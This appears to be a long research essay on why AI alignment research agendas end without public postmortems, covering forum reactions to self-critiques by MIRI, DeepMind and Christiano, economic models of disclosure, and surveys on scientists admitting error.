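Many agendas also fade without anybody deciding to end them. By the catalogue's rough estimate, Conjecture's cognitive emulation work had 11 people in 2023 and between one and ten in 2024. The Alignment of Complex Systems group stopped its work on interactions between language models but continued other research, which may have felt to its members like an ordinary change of emphasis. People in that position may never think to write a postmortem.

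Even when a project clearly ends, the people who understand it best may already have left. The 2024 Graveyard lists 14 people under "Old-school OpenAI", including both leaders of Superalignment. People who leave have new jobs to do, and their former colleagues may not know enough to explain decisions they did not make.

Silence can also mean that the work is confidential or unfinished. MIRI kept its results private partly because it thought they might help people build dangerous AI. The 2023 edition listed no public output that year from the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic arguments, because the researchers were still developing their framework. They released several papers on it later. Some researchers may also have explained a failure privately to their funders.

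### Sunk costs, reputation and contracts

Other reasons are less flattering and harder to document. Researchers who have spent years on an idea may prefer to call it dormant, because calling it dead would mean admitting that the years were wasted. They might use a label such as "supposedly not dead", but so might researchers who sincerely intend to return to the work.

Well-known researchers have more reputation to lose from an admission than newcomers do, while silence does them little harm because readers rarely object when nobody publishes a document that nobody promised. The only postmortem in the table fits this explanation, since it came from a small group whom the compilers called MIRI's "youngbloods". One case is weak evidence, however, and a small group also needs approval from fewer colleagues before publishing.

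Employment is the best-documented pressure to stay quiet. Ngo grants that it is normal not to criticise one's employer in public, but he thinks leaders of a movement need to be willing to do it. In May 2024, the same month that Superalignment ended, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and people who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 14 people in the Graveyard, had refused and expected to lose his. After the report, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

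The agreement did not forbid people to admit that their own research had failed. But an honest account of a project inside a company often includes the company's decisions, and saying that Superalignment had been short of computing power would have meant criticising OpenAI. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had nothing critical to report. The non-disparagement terms have been a weaker explanation since then, yet a full review of Superalignment has still not appeared. Ordinary confidentiality duties, which continue after a person leaves, may be part of the reason, although they do not prevent OpenAI from publishing a review itself.

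## How readers received the best-known self-critiques

Researchers deciding whether to admit a failure can get some guidance from how readers received six well-known documents: MIRI's updates of December 2020 and January 2024, Christiano's review of RLHF, the DeepMind team's report on sparse autoencoders, its later piece on its pragmatic pivot, and Ngo's history of the field. Readers were mostly kind to MIRI and the DeepMind team, which admitted failures, and tougher on Christiano, who defended his record. Ngo got plenty of both kind and tough responses.

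| Document | Praise for honesty | Dispute over the facts | Charges about motive | Complaints that it was late or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF review, 25 January 2023 | A little | A great deal | Self-justification, mostly in 2026 | Yes, for ignoring ChatGPT |
| MIRI's new strategy, January 2024 | A great deal | Little | Past dishonesty, but no charge of repositioning found | Hardly any |
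| Sparse autoencoder report, March 2025 | Yes | Yes, over what the experiment tested | None found | Yes, for drawing too narrow a lesson |
| Pragmatic pivot, December 2025 | Yes | Little, but much dispute over strategy | None found | Yes, for arriving late |
| Ngo's history, August 2026 | Yes | A great deal | Yes, over the status he gained | Yes, for neglecting the benefits of safety work |

MIRI's 2020 admission is not in the table because its reception is hard to trace. But MIRI put the bad news more plainly to LessWrong readers than to newsletter subscribers. Its summary on the forum listed Soares's words "largely failed" among the highlights of the update.

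Christiano's review scored 110 karma on the Alignment Forum, but karma measures interest more than agreement, so it is not much help in comparing the documents. On the EA Forum, for example, a comment on MIRI's 2024 update ended up with negative karma even though more readers marked agreement than disagreement. The commenter welcomed the new strategy as better than MIRI's "deceptively dignified" resignation to death, a jab at an essay in which Yudkowsky had proposed facing defeat with dignity. The commenter apologised for being nasty but left the comment up, arguing that MIRI should know how many people distrusted it. Someone replied that people usually find MIRI candid even when they disagree with it, and that the essay had been confusing rather than dishonest.

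### Praise for honesty

MIRI received the warmest praise, in 2024, for its decision to put policy and communications first. One commenter admired the "impressive epistemic humility" this must have taken for such a prestigious research organisation, and guessed that the decision had been painful for people who had devoted their lives to finding a technical solution. The commenter later had to assure another reader that the compliment was sincere. A second commenter called the change rational, timely and humble, and said they had been hoping for a while that MIRI would make it.

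The second compliment suggests that some readers were praising MIRI for adopting a view they already held. The main comments were about the new plan. People asked whether a research institute could succeed in politics, whether it should promote human enhancement instead, and why it published on forums rather than in journals. None of them asked what the earlier research had found or why it had gone so slowly. One critic worried that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and meanwhile discourage people from doing technical work. This concern was also about the future, so MIRI faced little pressure to explain its earlier research.

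Readers of the sparse autoencoder report were more interested in the failure itself. A LessWrong moderator added the report to the site's curated list of posts that moderators most want people to read. The moderator liked that the team had published negative results, explained how those results had changed its views, and seemed to have changed them by about the right amount.

The report also led another researcher, Marks, to reconsider some of his own work, though other results had already begun to change his mind. He and his colleagues had used sparse autoencoders to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. Simply deleting gendered words later proved to work well on the same task. Marks said in the thread that this made him less confident that his method would work on harder problems. He still thought it had an advantage when researchers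 have no data that isolates the unwanted concept.

Ngo's readers thanked him for the history, and one said the sequence was changing part of their worldview. Another said they had found the overhang argument extremely convincing but now saw recent events as reasonable evidence against it. But a former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, who had argued against some of the decisions Ngo described, wrote in response to *What just happened?* that "my main update is i was right about all this". He may well have been right, but a self-critique does less good if the people who agree with it think it applies only to others.

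### Disputes over the facts

The comment thread on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was largely about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. It also revealed a problem with the evidence that neither he nor Habryka had mentioned. A commenter explained that OpenAI had trained the supposedly RLHF-free GPT-3.5 model to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Some people use the term RLHF broadly enough to include that method. In that case, the modest difference Christiano had seen between the two GPT-3.5 models was between two ways of using human ratings, and it couldn't show how well a chatbot would do without them.

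One reader had tried to hold conversations with an older model, found them unimpressive, and noticed a clear improvement the day ChatGPT came out. Another thought journalists and investors were mainly excited by a free and convenient chat window. Habryka was one of the few people in these threads who offered to bet on a prediction, which would settle part of the question better than impressions could. He predicted that if Microsoft tried to repair its Bing chatbot without RLHF, the chatbot would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

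Some critics also argued that a model trained only to predict human text stays close to what people write, and that RLHF removes this protection. Christiano answered that their examples were cherry-picked or misleading and that he didn't see what safety property was being lost. He asked them to spell out the argument or provide direct evidence. The exchange was useful for anyone choosing a training method, but it had little to do with whether he had judged his own past work fairly.

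A commenter on Ngo's post about overhang raised a more basic objection, that he was attacking the wrong claim. Ngo had argued that doing things earlier normally lets people do more later, so speeding up AI now should not slow it down in future. Defenders of the overhang argument accept that faster work now brings powerful AI sooner. They think that if it arrives while computing power is still scarce, it will then improve more slowly, leaving more months to study models that are nearly dangerous. Ngo asked for the best written version of this argument. The commenter knew of no great one and pointed him to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and to Christiano's posts, including the ones Ngo was criticising. People had used the argument for years to justify important decisions, so the lack of a full written defence supports Ngo's complaint about how loosely they reasoned. It also means he may have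 refuted a version that its best defenders don't hold.

A smaller dispute ended in partial agreement. Ngo had used an investment by Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, as an example of people in AI safety speeding up AI. One reader thought it unfair to group Aschenbrenner, who openly favours a race, with people who don't. Ngo answered that Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, and another commenter had pointed out that Carl Shulman was the fund's research director. The reader moved toward Ngo's view but still found the grouping somewhat misleading.

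### Complaints that an admission was late or stopped short

One commenter on the pragmatic pivot thanked Nanda for writing about it because "most people pivot quietly". The same commenter had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems years before, and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. They blamed what they called the community's "genius worship", especially of Chris Olah, a founder of the field. Teams that are slow to admit an error can expect this kind of criticism from people who had already recognized it. The complaint is fair, but it also gives other teams a reason not to admit their errors publicly.

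Ngo objected to the direction of the pivot, not its timing. He thought that the most important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that nobody can predict how they will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that might produce results within ten years. He wrote that most of the AI safety field was Goodharting, which means chasing a measure until it no longer reflects the goal. He thought the measure was writing persuasive memos for politicians, and he saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction. Later in the thread he made a similar complaint about AI research in general, saying that with deep learning, researchers had paused the effort to understand thinking in order to improve "more legible metrics".

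Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that many people sincerely believe modest steps can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world comes from such steps. Ngo then edited his comment to say that the team's approach was more principled than the other work he was criticising.

The team's history partly answers Ngo, because the team turned to proxy tasks after learning little from an easy metric in 2024. But a proxy task is also a metric, so a team could learn to suppress a model's awareness of being tested without learning much about how the model recognises a test.

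Marks thought the sparse autoencoder report had drawn too narrow a lesson. He argued that researchers should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, not just of autoencoders, if an obvious method that has nothing to do with interpretability does better on a task. He counted linear probes as such a method when researchers use them only to classify text. A respondent conceded much of this but suggested that simple methods might stop being good enough as models change. Nine months later the team adopted a broader change of strategy, so Marks's complaint may have been an early sign of where its thinking was going.

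The most upvoted comment on the first post of Ngo's sequence was Wei Dai's complaint that Ngo had left out MIRI's plan to build the AI itself. Ngo replied that he found this frustrating, because the comment barely engaged with his post and left readers to work out which of his claims it affected. The omission mattered in a history that criticised Open Philanthropy's strategy, but Dai didn't explain what Ngo should have concluded from it.

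### Charges about motive

In 2023, Habryka came closest to questioning Christiano's good faith. He recalled that Christiano had thought RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, and said he felt a bit like calling Christiano out on it, but added that he might be misremembering. Ngo questioned Christiano's good faith openly three and a half years later, when he wrote in the comments on his own post that he had to treat Christiano as "basically just defending his past self".

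Some commenters were not convinced. One said the review didn't seem bad or inconsistent enough to make self-deception a better explanation than an honest attempt to weigh the arguments. Another objection in the same thread was harder to reconcile with Ngo's theory that people favour arguments for work that brings them money and prestige. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, another OpenAI researcher, had left the company for a small organisation that does alignment theory. Ngo answered that he was mainly describing what happens to people after they join a prestigious company, and that the rewards of staying shrink after a few years. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because it then fits both people who stay and people who leave.

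Ngo faced a similar charge. The reader who told him that his contrarian views had probably raised his status added that Ngo, too, might be following incentives. This was the only clear suggestion of strategic repositioning in any of the main discussions, but the reader didn't accuse him of admitting errors to gain followers. Nobody seems to have made the charge against MIRI's 2024 strategy or either of the DeepMind documents, although all three offered possible grounds for it.

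The subject of each document may explain the difference. The DeepMind team presented an experiment, and Marks argued about it. Ngo wrote about people's motives, so his readers asked about him. This is only a guess from a few cases, but if it is right, researchers who dread personal attacks have a reason to publish numbers.

### How to tell repositioning from a change of mind

Outsiders can't see why authors admitted an error, but they can often see what the authors gained and what they gave up. A gain proves little by itself, because a new project that really is better than the old one will also attract funding and staff. A sacrifice is better evidence of a real change of mind, especially if the authors could have avoided it by keeping quiet. If authors voiced their doubts before they had a new project, they can hardly have been advertising it.

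MIRI's 2020 admission was probably not an attempt at repositioning. MIRI said it was still regrouping and looking for plans that might have a chance of working, so it had no next project to promote.

The 2024 update is harder to judge because it did promote a new direction. That direction later brought MIRI record donations, but they came almost two years after the update, and MIRI had admitted failure three years before it. MIRI also gave up the work it was best known for, including its Agent Foundations team. One commenter who liked the new strategy worried that staff chosen for technical skill and optimism about alignment might not be suited to policy work. MIRI also cited a change among policymakers, who had begun to talk seriously about extinction since the release of ChatGPT. All this looks much more like a change of mind.

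Ngo's case is more mixed, because publishing the history helped the foundational research he was promoting but probably lost him goodwill among former colleagues. He thought he deserved less credit for leaving OpenAI than for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, with less money and prestige. That earlier move was a real sacrifice, though he joined OpenAI the next year.

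The dates support him somewhat, because he had made much the same case for curiosity and fundamental science in his comment on DeepMind's pivot, eight months before he published the history. He was also promoting agent foundations, which even one of its early contributors described in a comment as an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems companies are now building.

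Ngo probably believes what he wrote and also benefits from it. The test can't show how much each of these mattered, but future evidence may. In *What just happened?* he wrote that research should aim at deep scientific understanding and come from people with high integrity, and he asked readers to watch whether he keeps to this standard or explains why he changed it. He also told a commenter that he would reconsider how he was spending his time if he hadn't made significant progress by the end of 2026, though he didn't say what would count as significant.

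### Kulveit on credit for steps not taken

Ngo wanted the community to trust people who are willing to turn down money, prestige and power. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group, replied that Ngo was underestimating how hard this is.

Kulveit wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken", using his own group as an example. At its first retreat in early 2023, the members discussed how language models were held back by having nowhere to work things out, as people do with pen and paper. They also discussed software that would let models act in the world and ways to make models better at such tasks. They thought these ideas would clearly speed up AI, so they didn't write about them and worked on theory instead. Kulveit argued that if they had pursued the ideas, the group might have grown and its members might have become richer and more famous. In reality, it had trouble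 keeping people and raising money.

Kulveit's second example was Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo had praised for standing up to OpenAI. People listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked there. Kulveit argued that someone with even more foresight would never have joined the company, so nobody would cite that person as a model of integrity. He added that the same was partly true of Ngo, whose years at DeepMind and OpenAI had brought him attention and some of the money that let him work on whatever interested him.

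John Wentworth agreed with the facts but thought Kulveit's comment was "missing a mood". He said he could probably earn ten times his income by working on AI capabilities, but that he cared much more about not dying. He argued that to anyone who keeps that in mind, having trouble finding staff and funding is obviously better than helping to cause extinction. He suspected that people who start weighing the options without feeling this are already looking for an excuse.

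Kulveit doubted that most people could live this way for long. In his experience, people rarely decide to do harm for money, because their beliefs shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful. Clever people just produce better justifications. He thought he knew tens of people who could handle the pressure sensibly, but he believed many others managed it only by letting fear of doom override everything else they wanted, which he considered unhealthy and bad for conceptual research. He would rather change what the community rewards than ask for repeated sacrifice.

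Wentworth granted that this described most people, but he himself treated any pull toward conventional status as a trap. He thought following it mostly teaches people to conform and leaves them with less power than they expected. He suspected most people have to learn this the hard way.

Ngo answered that he was trying to improve a few leaders, not the average researcher, because their example would make it easier for others. He also expected groups that do give credit for steps not taken to achieve more in the long run, even if they stayed small and lost the people who couldn't accept less money or status. But he conceded that Ben Hoffman's experience supported Kulveit's side. Hoffman, an early critic of OpenAI, had made some of the same points years earlier, and few people had noticed.

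Other commenters tried to check the claim about status. One searched YouTube and found many videos of Ngo, but only a couple of talks by Scott Garrabrant, a theorist who never joined an AI company. This is a poor measure of respect, since some researchers dislike giving talks. Habryka replied that people in his circle respect Garrabrant highly and count having worked at an AI company as a serious mark against someone. Another reader listed well-known figures who had never worked at one, including Yudkowsky and Soares. The replies suggest that Kulveit's rule holds less well among LessWrong regulars than in the wider field.

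The credit Kulveit wants is also hard to give in practice. One commenter joked that anyone can claim not to have done things. Another suggested publishing a coded fingerprint of a dangerous idea and revealing the idea once someone else had used it. Someone who had considered this for their own ideas replied that proving an idea was any good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which is too much work for an idea one doesn't intend to pursue. Kulveit agreed that such credit is hard to assign. He also clarified that his group's money troubles were mostly from 2023 to 2025, and that it had since received more funding and was growing.

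Kulveit points out a real problem with self-assessments. A researcher who dropped a harmful project before starting it has no failure to confess, while one who did the work and regretted it has a story people want to read. If readers admire only the second researcher, they slightly reward the mistake as well as the candor. Ngo's suggestion that researchers publish the reasons for their decisions would help the first researcher more than a confession could, because it would leave a dated record of the choice.

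### What happens outside the threads

Much of the criticism that matters never appears in a public comment thread. Marks admitted that he had been leaving his views about which tasks suit interpretability in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages" instead of writing them up publicly. Habryka and Christiano were partly arguing about what each had said in earlier conversations. Ngo and Marks had the most careful exchange under *What just happened?* and ended it by arranging to meet in person. They still disagreed at that point, and the thread doesn't show whether either later changed his mind.

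Threads also leave out people who decided not to comment. Someone who depends on a company or funder for work has good reason not to criticise it under a real name, and a friend of the author may prefer to write privately. Threads also can't show how many researchers read the attacks on Christiano and chose not to review their own work.

The effects on careers are even harder to see. Ngo thinks that some members of the LessWrong community were wary of him while he was seeking power, and that this is one reason he didn't find his current mentors until much later. The comments on his posts at the time wouldn't have revealed this. A friendly thread doesn't show that an admission was safe, since a hiring manager or grantmaker who thought less of the author would have had no reason to say so there. Unlike threads, experiments on how people judge those who admit mistakes can at least compare an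 admission with silence.

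## What economic models predict about admitting failure

Researchers deciding whether to admit a failure have to guess what readers will conclude from their silence. Economists have studied a similar choice in markets where sellers know their products' faults and buyers don't. In the simplest models, sellers gain nothing by staying silent, because buyers then assume the worst. Alignment researchers often stay silent anyway, so the question is which of the models' assumptions fail in their field.

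### Why silence should give a failure away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or state a minimum, such as "at least three apples", but may not lie. Buyers who see no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have charged more by mentioning them. By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six.

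The argument carries over to research agendas. Suppose each agenda is worth between 0 and 100, all values are equally common, and every researcher has evidence of their own agenda's true value. Researchers want readers to value their agendas as highly as possible, and they can either publish the evidence or withhold it.

1. If everyone keeps quiet, readers value each agenda at the average, 50. Researchers whose agendas are worth more than 50 therefore do better by publishing.
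2. Only agendas worth 0 to 50 now lack published evidence, so readers value those at 25. Researchers with agendas worth between 25 and 50 publish too.
3. The average among the rest falls to 12.5, then to about 6, then to about 3, and each time the better half publish.
4. In the end, only researchers whose agendas are worth 0 have nothing to gain by publishing.

Economists call this unravelling. Readers who understand it will assume the worst about silent researchers from the start. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes the result as surprising at the time, because George Akerlof had shown in 1970 that markets can work badly when sellers know more than buyers.

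Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. Buyers respond with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considered buyers who have time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a progress report that describes three successes could likewise assume that the team's fourth-best result was no better than the third.

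Of the six agendas from 2023 that had ended or faded by 2025, only one had a public account of its failure. If alignment research worked like Grossman's market, nearly every failed agenda would have one.

### When readers can't tell whether there is anything to disclose

Milgrom pointed out that buyers in the simple model can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know". *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), which examines why managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts, assumes that investors can't check this claim. Some managers have no news, and investors can't distinguish them from managers who are hiding bad news.

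An example shows how much this matters. Let an agenda's value, x, be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A researcher has evidence of x with probability q, and otherwise has nothing to publish. Researchers with evidence publish it if x is above some threshold t and stay silent if it is below. The threshold solves this equation:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + q·t²/2] / [(1 − q) + q·t]

The denominator is the share of researchers who are silent, made up of 1 − q who have no evidence and q·t who are hiding some. The numerator multiplies each group's share by the average value of its agendas, which is 1/2 for researchers without evidence and t/2 for those hiding it. The fraction is therefore the average value of a silent researcher's agenda, and readers will assume that value. A researcher at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so the fraction equals t, which simplifies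 to t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that a researcher has evidence (q) | Threshold below which researchers hide it (t) | Share of silent researchers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

When only half of researchers have evidence, those who stay silent about bad results can easily be mistaken for researchers who have none, and 41% of those with evidence hide it. When 90% have evidence, readers are more suspicious of silence, and only 24% of those with evidence hide it. If everyone has evidence, the threshold is 0 and unravelling is complete, so no one hides it.

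In the table, though, a higher q means both that more evidence exists and that readers expect more of it. To separate the two, suppose that half of researchers have evidence, but readers have a 50% chance of learning whether any particular researcher does. The threshold then falls from 0.41 to 0.28, although nobody has more evidence than before. In a later model by Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the threshold also falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information. So if researchers or funders announce that an experiment has taken place, even without giving its results, fewer bad results should stay hidden.

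Honest researchers with nothing to report also stand to gain from this. Their agendas are worth 0.5 on average, but readers value them at 0.41 in the table's first row and 0.24 in the second, because readers can't tell these researchers from those who are hiding failures.

### What an admission implies about the researcher

Readers may also use an admission to judge the person who makes it. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) uses the fear of being judged to explain why managers continue failing projects. A manager usually knows more than the employer about how a project is going. Dropping it would reveal that the original decision was a mistake, and the employer might conclude that the manager has poor judgement. A manager can therefore continue a project they know is failing.

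This explanation only works if the employer doesn't already know the bad news, because otherwise continuing can't hide it. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, tested the idea in experiments and found that differences in what the two sides knew were key to when people persisted with failing choices. They saw this as encouraging, since organisations can change who knows what. In the invented example of the lie-detection probe, the group's leader would have had much less reason to continue if the funder had seen the comparison with the baseline a year earlier.

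Reputation can also make people change course too readily. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. Able managers tend to have better information, which justifies a stronger response. A newcomer can therefore look able by overreacting to new information. Veterans react too little, because a large change of direction would suggest that their earlier decisions rested on poor information.

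If this is right, readers should give more weight to a veteran's admission than to a newcomer's. The model predicts that a young company will change direction quickly, as Conjecture did, but a sensible young company might also do so if it had invested little in its first experiments. Soares and Yudkowsky were veterans by the time MIRI admitted failure in 2020, so the admission is fairly strong evidence that they had lost confidence in the work, even though it gave little detail.

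### Escalation of commitment and sunk costs

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for people putting more into a failing course of action. Barry Staw's 1976 experiment made the idea famous. Participants played an executive at a company with falling income. Some chose which of two product lines would receive an extra $10 million, while others read that somebody else had chosen. They then saw how both lines had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Staw found that people gave far more to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves, although who made the first choice doesn't affect where the new money would do the most good.

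Later researchers have had mixed success in repeating this famous result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used Staw's materials with 365 people, a sample about 50% larger than his. Responsibility for the first decision made no detectable difference (p = 0.828), and people gave more money to whichever product was doing better. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw, lists this failure and a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

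However, the failed replication may be less informative about researchers than about ordinary investors. In Staw's version, participants who made the first choice also wrote a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out because it might have affected the results in other ways. Alignment researchers have usually justified their agendas in writing, often publicly and under their own names, so the missing step could be the one that matters most for them.

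The evidence is better for the broader sunk cost effect, in which people continue with something because they have already spent money, time or effort on it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) found that theatregoers who had paid more for a season ticket went to more plays over the next six months, and attributed this to a wish not to appear wasteful. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery and then let them swap it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own.

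Most people in that experiment did switch, and a short task is a poor substitute for years spent on a research agenda. But researchers who persist may also be responding sensibly to how other people treat them. In three experiments with 3,888 people, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (*Staying the Course*) found that observers entrusted 29% more money to decision makers who had escalated their commitment. Umphres (2020) found that observers saw people who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident, but that the pattern reversed when there was no earlier investment.

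These findings are more worrying than the model by Kanodia and colleagues, in which managers persist to hide something, because here observers knew about the decision to persist and rewarded it. The observers weren't alignment researchers, though, and forum readers mostly responded kindly when MIRI and DeepMind changed course. Donors or future employers may still be less sympathetic to a researcher who does the same.

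### How dependence on one funder raises the price

A simple sum shows why funder dependence could matter. Suppose that an admission of failure would reduce the chance of a grant renewal by 30 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.30 multiplied by the share of the budget that the funder supplies:

- If the funder supplies 60%, the expected loss is 18% of the budget.
- If the funder supplies 20%, the expected loss is 6%.

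For a group that spends $1 million a year, that is $180,000 or $60,000. The 30-point figure is invented, and a funder who values candor might become more willing to renew.

The calculation also assumes that only one funder reacts. If a group has five funders who each supply 20% of its budget, and all five read the admission and react the same way, the expected loss is 30% of the budget. Having several funders therefore reduces the expected loss only if some of them don't react or would judge the failure more kindly. If they decide independently, the group is also less likely to lose all its funding at once.

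Hiding a failure is also risky if the funder might find out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the failure comes to light, and that the funder would then be 60 percentage points less likely to renew. Staying silent then lowers the expected chance of renewal by 30 points, the same as admitting the failure. A funder who checks results carefully can therefore make candor the better choice for the researcher without promising to forgive anything.

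### How well the assumptions fit alignment research

Many readers of alignment research are experts, which should encourage disclosure. They may know that a team has run an experiment, and if the team doesn't report it for a long time, they can guess that it went badly. Donors and newcomers often can't make that inference. In the model in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014), a firm is less likely to disclose a product's faults when more of its customers are unaware that it might have any. So a team that depends mainly on specialists should face more pressure to disclose its failures than one that raises money from the public.

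Grossman's seller discloses only because silence lowers the price, though, so expert readers are not enough if their opinions don't affect the authors' prospects. People in the field knew that OpenAI's Superalignment team must have learned something about its plan, yet no full review appeared. OpenAI doesn't depend on alignment researchers for its income, and the team's leaders had other work.

Altruism is harder to model because it can make researchers either more or less willing to disclose their failures. Many alignment researchers want to help others avoid their mistakes. If that raises the payoff from publishing by 0.1, the threshold in the first row of the table falls from 0.41 to 0.32. But researchers who think their organisation is helping to prevent a catastrophe may see lost funding as a loss to the world. MIRI also feared that publishing its ideas could help people build dangerous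 AI. If such worries lower the payoff from publishing by 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.52.

The models also require evidence that readers can check easily. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. DeepMind's comparison of probes is easier to check than MIRI's report of feeling less confused. Grossman suggested that sellers who can't prove quality offer a warranty tied to something everyone can observe, as a lawyer does by charging $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. Researchers building a lie detector could similarly promise to stop if it fell short of a stated accuracy. Such a promise is much harder to write for research on AI systems that don't exist yet.

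Finally, unravelling assumes that everyone agrees which results are bad. Nanda and Marks drew different lessons from the same probing experiment, and readers who disagree about which result would be worst can't all interpret silence the same way. Disagreement may still help before the results are in. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), people who start with different beliefs each expect more informative evidence to bring the other closer, on average, to their own view. A believer in a research agenda and a sceptic may therefore both welcome a test, and the believer will probably find it easier to promise publication before the test than after a disappointing result.

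## What surveys and experiments in other sciences show about admitting error

Psychologists and economists have used surveys, hypothetical scenarios and career data following retractions to study how colleagues treat scientists who turn out to be wrong. Scientists seem to expect more damage from failure than an honest failure usually causes, but the evidence is least reassuring for early-career scientists.

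### Psychologists who disowned their own findings

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed "power poses" change how people feel and behave, an effect she had helped to report. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to submit statements about findings of their own that they had stopped believing. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the project. Contributors had to have lost confidence in their main result because of a flaw in the study's design or analysis, not just because other people had failed to replicate it, and they had to take responsibility for the flaw.

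The project received 13 statements, at least two of them from its own organizers. Seven admitted some form of p-hacking, which means analysing data in several ways and favouring the version that supports the hypothesis. Christopher Chabris, for example, wrote that he and a co-author had tried different rules for discarding unusual data in a study of 16 chess masters, then picked an uncommon rule that gave the result they wanted. Readers of the original paper could not have known this. The statement is very specific about the error, but it came late, because the paper dated from 1992.

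Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine acted much faster. A colleague who wanted to use their public data in a workshop questioned their statistical model. Within a couple of days, they found that their key effect disappeared in a better model, and they immediately asked the journal to retract the paper.

Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of the cases they described were on the public record. Those who had kept quiet gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

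| Reason for not disclosing the loss of confidence | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about it | 68% |
| The finding had not attracted much attention | 46% |
| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

Concern for reputation was the least common reason, although people may understate it even in an anonymous survey. The most common reason is respectable, but it doesn't justify complete silence, because a scientist can publish a doubt and say that it is unconfirmed.

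About 12% of the respondents, or some 38 people, had a case that met the project's rules, roughly three times the number of statements the project had. Many psychologists had probably never heard of the project. The survey also spread through social media and mailing lists, some of them devoted to research methods, and readers of those lists may be unusually alert to their own errors. Even so, most people who could have made a statement evidently didn't. This fits Dye's model of disclosure, since readers of a published paper can't tell that its author has stopped believing it.

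### Fear of publishing null results

Many scientists also hesitate to publish null results, which are results that don't support the hypothesis, even though these are less embarrassing than errors. *The state of null results* (Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand, 2025) reports a survey of 11,069 researchers in 166 countries by the publisher Springer Nature. Among those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal.

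The survey asked people who had not tried to share their null results what worried them, and asked people who had published theirs what happened. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a chapter of the same report, gives both sets of answers:

| Consequence | Feared by those who had not tried (1,489 people) | Reported by those who had published (1,228 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Peers viewing them negatively | 21% | 8% |
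| Embarrassment or feeling like a failure | 16% | 7% |
| Harm to their career | 13% | 6% |

Researchers' fears about publishing null results look two to three times too large. But people who expected trouble had more reason not to publish, so the right-hand column may underrepresent them. The survey also worded its first two consequences as "concerns" even for people who had published, and Springer Nature has a commercial interest in persuading scientists to submit more papers. The most common worry was that journals would reject null results. Of those who had not tried to publish one, 69% thought acceptance was unlikely, whereas 58% of people who had submitted one said the journal accepted their most recent paper.

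According to *The state of null results*, 20% of those who had published null results reported a positive effect on their career, over three times the share who reported harm. A researcher in Finland heard from someone who had cancelled a similar study after reading the researcher's paper. But a physicist in the United States lost a grant after showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases.

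Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of machine learning researchers. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the field's reviewers and incentives favour positive results, but doesn't measure this. It cites a 2021 model in which publishing negative results benefits even competing researchers, unless the winner takes everything. Alignment researchers compete for grants and attention, which several groups can win at once, so by this reasoning most of them should want everyone to publish failures.

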